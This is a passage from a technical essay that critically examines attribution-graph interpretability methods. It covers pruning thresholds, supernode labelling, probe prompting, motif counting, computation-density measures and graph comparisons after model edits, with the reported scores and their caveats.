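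These tests support the main arrows in the diagram. They don't show that it is complete, because the features it omits were still present in the model during the tests. Lindsey and colleagues call such diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

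### Leaving out "boring" features

Ameisen and colleagues scored how well automatically pruned graphs account for the model's behaviour, but they deliberately did not measure the sufficiency of their hand-made diagrams. They explain that these diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features representing that an addition prompt is a maths problem.

For example, the diagram for "calc: 36+59=" has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together they produce 95. A feature that responds to maths problems in general would presumably be just as active on 36+58, so it doesn't help explain why the answer is 95 and not 94. But without it, the model might not answer with a number at all.

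A low sufficiency score for such a diagram would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that the researchers had left out familiar background or missed a second mechanism. But without a score, readers can't tell how much is missing. Ameisen and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much information such diagrams lose, and what kind.

Which features are boring also depends on the question. The "capital" features in the Dallas graph help explain why the model named a capital and not just any city in Texas, but they are background if the question is why it named Austin and not Sacramento.

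A diagram can also mislabel the nodes it includes. When Ameisen and colleagues checked their addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. They had labeled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, when it was a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. With that label, a diagram would show the last digit as already computed while the model was still combining the inputs.

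### Comparing families of prompts

Ameisen and colleagues suggest leaving out boring features in a more principled way, by comparing a family of related prompts and ignoring any feature present in all of them. For addition prompts, this would remove a general feature for maths problems but keep features specific to 36 and 59.

It may also remove real steps that the prompts share. Birardi checked whether 39 features from the Dallas graph carried over to the matching prompt about Oakland, and 25 did, including features for "capital", "state" and "containing". The 25 came from early layers (6.3 on average), while the other 14 came from later ones (16.4 on average) and mostly promoted particular words, such as "Austin".

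Ignoring the shared features would therefore remove "capital", one of the main steps in the diagram by Lindsey and colleagues. If every prompt instead mentioned Dallas but asked for a different fact about its state, the comparison would tend to remove "Dallas" and "Texas" and keep "capital". Researchers would still have to decide which family of prompts suits their question.

The comparison can also fail to remove background when a transcoder splits a concept over several features, as it did on the twelve "during" prompts. If different sums activated different features for maths problems, no single feature would appear on every prompt, and the comparison would keep them all. Comparing supernodes would avoid this, but researchers would first have to group the features by hand.

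Studying several prompts also tests whether an explanation applies beyond one example. In their joint post with other laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" that can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but do not directly show how it adds any two numbers. They suggest that future methods could merge graphs from several prompts. For now, even an accurate diagram of the Dallas prompt explains only one answer, not how the model recalls capitals in general.

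### Choosing groups with probe prompts

Birardi tries to automate much of the manual work with a method called probe prompting. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one prompt by hand, and Birardi estimates that the method cuts the first analysis to 10–20 minutes. It works in four steps:

1. Rank the features by influence and keep the top ones up to a cumulative cutoff. The user picks the cutoff from a chart, and the experiments in the November 2025 version used values between 60% and 80%.
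2. Have a language model propose concepts that might matter and write short test prompts, called probes, about them. A person reviews the probes.
3. Run the probes and record how strongly each feature responds to each token.
4. Sort the features by fixed rules, name them and merge those with the same name into supernodes.

The probes for a version of the prompt about Wilmington include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". A feature that responds most strongly to the same content word in at least 80% of probes counts as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that usually responds most strongly to linking words such as "is" counts as promoting a nearby content word, so its label might be "Say (Dover)".

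A third rule looks for features that respond to most of a sentence, which Birardi treats as representing relationships. It uses this measure:

sparsity = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

Activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a sparsity of 0.8, while activations of 10, 8, 7, 8 and 7 have a mean of 8 and a sparsity of 0.2. A feature can count as a relationship feature if its median sparsity across the probes is below 0.45. The method leaves out any feature that doesn't meet a category's conditions on at least 60% of probes.

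The rules depend on lists of English linking words, and the method initially failed to form any valid groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit". These rules are easier to check than a researcher's intuition, but Birardi also tuned the thresholds by hand.

Birardi scored the subgraphs for five prompts on Neuronpedia, which counts features outside the selection as error. In the table, "whole graph" means the graph with all the features that Neuronpedia returned after its automatic pruning.

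| Prompt | Completeness, whole graph | Completeness, subgraph | Replacement, whole graph | Replacement, subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Dallas | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Capital, Oakland | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Opposite of "small" | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Diaphragm muscle | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

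On average, the completeness score falls by 8% and the replacement score by 23%. In the subgraphs, nearly half of the influence on the output no longer traces back to the prompt through selected features. Birardi argues that the lower replacement score reflects a higher level of abstraction rather than a loss of explanatory power.

Another of Birardi's results counts against this reading. On the Michael Jordan prompt, Birardi grouped the same features by their behaviour on the probes, by the similarity of their activations, and by layer. All three versions had a completeness of 0.81 and a replacement score of 0.49. Grouping features makes the diagram more abstract, but it did not change the scores, which fell only because the method had omitted features.

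For the same reason, the scores can't show whether the labels are right. Swapping the names "Texas" and "capital" would not change either score. Birardi therefore also measured how often features in a group peak on the same token. The result was 0.43 for groups based on probes, 0.30 for groups based on layers and 0.18 for groups based on similar activations. This comparison favours the probe method because its rules already use peak tokens to form the groups.

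In a revised version of the paper, 1,182 features passed the influence cutoff for the Dallas prompt. The method placed 458 of them in eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A reader can easily inspect eight supernodes but is unlikely to check all 458 features, so the diagram's reliability depends on the accuracy of its labels.

### The automatic and hand-made selections compared

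According to the revised version, the hand-made Dallas subgraph has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, both lower than for the automatic selection. Part of the gap may arise because the two graphs use different transcoders. Neuronpedia lists the hand-made graph under per-layer transcoders (PLTs), while Birardi used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). PLTs also gave the lower replacement score in the "telephone" example of Ameisen and colleagues.

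Birardi also tested both selections in the running model. For prompts about cities in 49 other states, Birardi suppressed features for the original state and amplified features from the Dallas graph. An attempt succeeded if the model's continuation contained "Austin".

| Features amplified | Average number per attempt | States with a success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 | 30% |
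| Hand-made groups | 4 | 38 of 49 | 26% |
| Top 21 by influence | 21 | 3 of 49 | 6% |
| Top 100 by influence | 100 | 6 of 49 | 12% |
| Top 200 by influence | 200 | 1 of 49 | 2% |
| Hand-made groups, labels shuffled | 3.4 | 0 of 49 | 0% |

The state counts exaggerate the advantage of the labelled groups, because Birardi tried seven combinations of groups for each state but only one set of top-ranked features. Success per attempt is a fairer comparison, and there the labelled groups still succeeded more than twice as often as the best set chosen by influence.

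One likely reason is that many of the most influential features aren't specific to the answer. In a similar test meant to make the model name Facebook's founder, amplifying only the top-ranked features produced generic question-answering text. Such features resemble the "boring" parts that Ameisen and colleagues leave out. They may be necessary for the original output, so an influence ranking correctly includes them, but they don't determine which name the model gives.

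The hand-made groups did almost as well as the automatic ones with about four amplified features per attempt, despite their replacement score of 0.30. The features in a small diagram can therefore steer the model towards a particular answer even when they account for less than a third of the influence behind it. The test doesn't show that those features are enough to produce the answer, because the rest of the model kept running. It was also lenient, since "Austin" could appear anywhere in the continuation and Birardi searched over a range of amplification strengths to find one that worked.

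## Using the size and shape of pruned graphs as data

Some researchers collect many pruned attribution graphs, count their nodes, edges or patterns, and draw conclusions about the model from the counts. Changing the pruning threshold changes the counts, so the threshold is part of the measurement.

### Counting three-node patterns

Biologists compare networks by their motifs, which are small patterns of connections that occur more often than expected by chance. Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, which Neuronpedia lists among its community projects, applies this idea to attribution graphs. Kenney analysed 99 graphs in nine task categories, each with 24 to 433 nodes and 82 to 31,265 edges.

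The program sorts every set of three nodes into one of 16 patterns. In a chain, A has an edge to B and B has an edge to C. A feedforward loop also has a direct edge from A to C. The program then rewires the graph at random 1,000 times, repeats the count, and calculates a score for each pattern:

Z = (count in the real graph − average count in the rewired graphs) / standard deviation in the rewired graphs

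Rewiring keeps the number of edges entering and leaving each node, so a pattern can't score highly just because a few nodes have unusually many connections. Kenney also describes the rewiring as keeping every edge pointing from an earlier layer to a later one. Feedforward loops were more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with an average Z of 25.7. However, the score still grows with the size of the graph, and for feedforward loops its correlation with the number of edges was 0.86.

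The other scores suggest that the rewiring didn't preserve the layer order. An attribution graph has no cycles, so two nodes can't have edges in both directions between them, and neither could two nodes in a rewired graph that kept the layer order. Yet Kenney reports average scores between −15 and −17 for several patterns with two-way edges, and a score can be negative only if some of the rewired graphs contain the pattern.

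Part of the excess of feedforward loops, which is the main result, follows from the order of the layers. In a graph without cycles, any three nodes that all connect to one another form a feedforward loop. When edges can point either way, some of these triples become cycles or contain two-way edges. One of Kenney's graphs has 69 nodes and 876 edges, which join 37% of all pairs. If we ignore the limits on each node's edges, placing 876 edges at random in any direction gives about 40% as many feedforward loops as placing them at random in layer order.

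Kenney found significant differences between task categories for 11 of the 16 patterns, but only six of the 16 can occur in an attribution graph, because it has no cycles. At least five of the 11 therefore never occur, and their scores can differ only because the rewired graphs differ, which depends on how many nodes and edges pruning left.

Even a correct rewiring procedure would not control for pruning. In a full graph, almost every permitted pair of features has an edge between them, however small its weight, so three features in different layers on the same token nearly always form a feedforward loop. A chain appears mainly where pruning has removed the direct edge from the first feature to the third.

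For example, suppose an output C gets 95% of its input from B and 5% from A, and B gets all its input from A. The edge scores are 0.95 for B to C, 0.95 for A to B and 0.05 for A to C. The first two account for 97.4% of the total, so an edge threshold of 98% keeps all three edges and gives a feedforward loop, while 95% keeps only the first two and gives a chain. Researchers use both settings in circuit-tracer.

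Kenney tested how the edge threshold affects a graph's profile of 16 scores. To compare graphs of different sizes, Kenney rescales each profile to a vector of length 1, which removes the correlation with the number of edges, and calculates the cosine similarity between vectors. Changing the edge threshold on a single graph gave similarities between 0.84 and 0.99, compared with 0.90 to 0.998 between task categories and 0.86 to 0.91 between three language models given the same prompt. Changing the threshold can therefore alter the profile as much as changing the task or the model. Kenney's graphs come from Neuronpedia, where pruning settings can differ from graph to graph.

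### Graph size as a measure of computation

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) uses the size of a subgraph to estimate how much of a model's computation a prediction requires. Each node in its graphs is the model's hidden state at one token and one stage of the computation, rather than a transcoder feature. Each edge is a contribution to that state from an attention head, an MLP or the residual stream. A 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer gives 6,302 nodes and about five million edges, over 99% of them from attention.

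The researchers measure the size of each contribution by adding up the absolute values in its vector. They divide this by the total for all contributions to the same node, which gives the edge's score. Starting at the output, they repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the subgraph, until they reach a fixed number of edges. They then run the model with every other edge set to zero and compare its predictions with the original ones:

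distance = ½ × sum over tokens of |original probability − new probability|

If the original probabilities of three tokens are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the new ones are 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is 0.2.

The researchers tested ten models at 26 subgraph sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of the edges. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Adding more edges then reduced the distance only slowly. The paper calls this "pervasive sparsity".

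The researchers tested many sizes, so this result doesn't depend on a single cutoff, but it does depend on how they choose the edges. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same group, reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of graph.

| | *Sparse or Dense?* | *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| Edge score | Raw size of the contribution | Share of all contributions to the node |
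| Cutoff | Minimum score | Fixed number of edges |
| Average prompt length | 20 words | 40 words |
| Subgraph reported to recover the most likely token | About 30% of edges (one model) | About 0.1% of edges |
| Conclusion | Computation is generally dense | Computation is sparse |

The two papers don't establish which change caused the difference, but the new edge score probably contributed. It may also partly explain why the later paper found that the smallest useful subgraphs lie mostly in early layers. The residual stream accumulates the output of every layer, so an update of a given size is a smaller share of a late node than of an early one. If the stream starts with a size of 1 and every layer adds 1, the second layer's update is 1/3 of the total so far and the thirtieth layer's is 1/31. Scores are then higher in early layers even if all the updates matter equally.

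The two papers agree better on comparisons between prompts. Both summarise each prompt by the area under the curve of distance against subgraph size, so a prompt that needs more edges gets a higher value. Different models rank the prompts similarly, with an average correlation of 0.48 in the earlier paper and 0.52 in the later one. In both, the values were somewhat higher when the model was less certain of the next token.

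Part of this link with uncertainty may come from the distance measure. Suppose removing edges lowers one token's logit by 1 relative to its only competitor. A probability of 99% would fall to about 97%, a distance of 0.02, while a probability of 50% would fall to 27%, a distance of 0.23. The same logit error therefore makes the uncertain prediction look much harder to reproduce.

The later paper also defines the area inconsistently, with subgraph size on a logarithmic scale in the text but a linear scale in the formula. On a linear scale, the first 1% of edges can add at most 0.01 to the area, so the measure would mostly reflect how slowly the predictions improve after that point.

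A subgraph can also be small because pruning has produced a different solution to the task from the one the model uses, as happened with the weight-sparse circuits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares two pruning methods on prompts such as "The princess lost her crown", where the model has to predict "her". One method uses adversarial sampling, which looks for conditions under which the selected parts fail. The other method, which omits this test, produces graphs that have far fewer parts and often look easier to interpret. But these graphs often perform the task better than the model, with close to 100% accuracy, which the paper treats as further evidence that they do not show how the model works. Their small size is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the model used.

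### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

Friedman and Song use the same cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for their graphs before and after they edit a fact in the model, so each feature has the same identity in both graphs. For each feature at each token position, they calculate the relative change in activation:

δ = (activation after − activation before) / larger of the two activations

A feature whose activation rises from 2 to 5 has a δ of 0.6. A feature that is active only after the edit has a δ of 1 and counts as having appeared, while one that is active only before it has a δ of −1 and counts as having disappeared. The main score multiplies the absolute value of δ by the change in the feature's influence on a single token, which is the old answer in the first graph and the new answer in the second.

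For a feature that appears in only one graph, this score equals its influence there, because δ is 1 or −1 and its influence in the other graph is zero. Friedman and Song report that nearly every feature has a δ of 1 or −1. Comparing the score with an ordinary influence ranking therefore mostly tests whether excluding features present in both graphs helps.

The researchers' score helped when they patched groups of features into the original model to promote the new answer. Without a filter for small changes, it beat the influence ranking on 9 to 11 of 12 edits, depending on group size. It had no consistent advantage for suppressing the old answer, and the influence ranking did better when the groups contained at most 1% of the candidates. A score based only on how a feature's outgoing edges changed did no better than random selection.

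By definition, a feature found on only one side was inactive on the other. But the researchers compute these values from a pair of graphs, and a node limit or a pruning threshold can exclude an active feature from a graph. They don't state whether they used either. If their program treats missing features as inactive, a feature with an activation of 5 in both models, and so a true δ of 0, could be counted as having appeared because its influence was just below the cutoff before the edit.

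In the published results for 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph were new, while 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. The features common to both graphs therefore make up 5.6% of the edited model's graph and 72.8% of the original. If these shares are typical of individual edits, the edited model's graph is about 13 times as large as the original. Pruning both graphs to the same number of nodes would have made the two shares equal, so a common node limit doesn't explain the difference.

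A more likely explanation is that the CLT, which learned its features from the original model, activates many extra features on the edited one. The CLT describes the edited model less well on prompts about the edited fact, where the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts.

To filter out small changes, Friedman and Song measure how much activations move on prompts about other subjects and keep only features that changed by more than the 99th percentile of those movements. This leaves 14.0% of the features in the edited model's graph as increases and 3.2% of those in the original graph as decreases. The filter would not reliably remove features lost to pruning, because a drop from 5 to a recorded value of 0 looks like a large change. Reading the activations directly from both models would show which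 changes are real.

The features from the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome suggest that many of the changes are real. Those that disappeared include one for the Louvre and one for the French Revolution, and those that appeared include features for ancient Rome and the papacy. But one highly ranked feature with no clear meaning was also among the top 15 in about half of the 25 pooled edits. It was active at the position where the edit changes the model's stored information, so the researchers suspect that it reflects the editing method and not the fact.

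### Node count and the spread of influence

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses measurements of pruned graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. The researchers trained a classifier on node counts, the distribution of activation and influence, and the pattern of connections. On arithmetic problems, the classifier rated a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best method that did not use graphs.

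Removing the statistics on activation and influence lowered this to 88.3%, while removing the pattern of connections lowered it only to 90.9%. Removing the group that includes the node count gave 89.6%, but that group also contains the probability of the predicted token, so the drop can't be attributed to graph size alone. The classifier can work without an explanation of why a measurement differs between correct and incorrect steps, but it may fail on a new kind of problem. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on school maths problems written in words, below the 62.6% of a method that used only the model's output scores.

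The node count depends on how evenly influence is spread, so it makes sense to use influence statistics alongside it. Suppose two prompts each have one token that activates 40 features, and all 40 have an edge to the output. On the first prompt, one feature has an influence of 0.61 and the other 39 have 0.01 each. On the second, each feature has 0.025. The token has an influence of 1 in both graphs, so the total influence in each is 2.0. The table shows the smallest set of nodes, not counting the output, that reaches each threshold.

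| Node threshold | Nodes kept, first prompt | Nodes kept, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 25 |
| 90% | 21 | 33 |
| 95% | 31 | 37 |
| 100% | 41 | 41 |

At 80%, the second graph has more than twelve times as many nodes as the first. But the model ran the same number of layers on both prompts, the full graphs have the same 80 edges, and every path from the token to the output has two steps.
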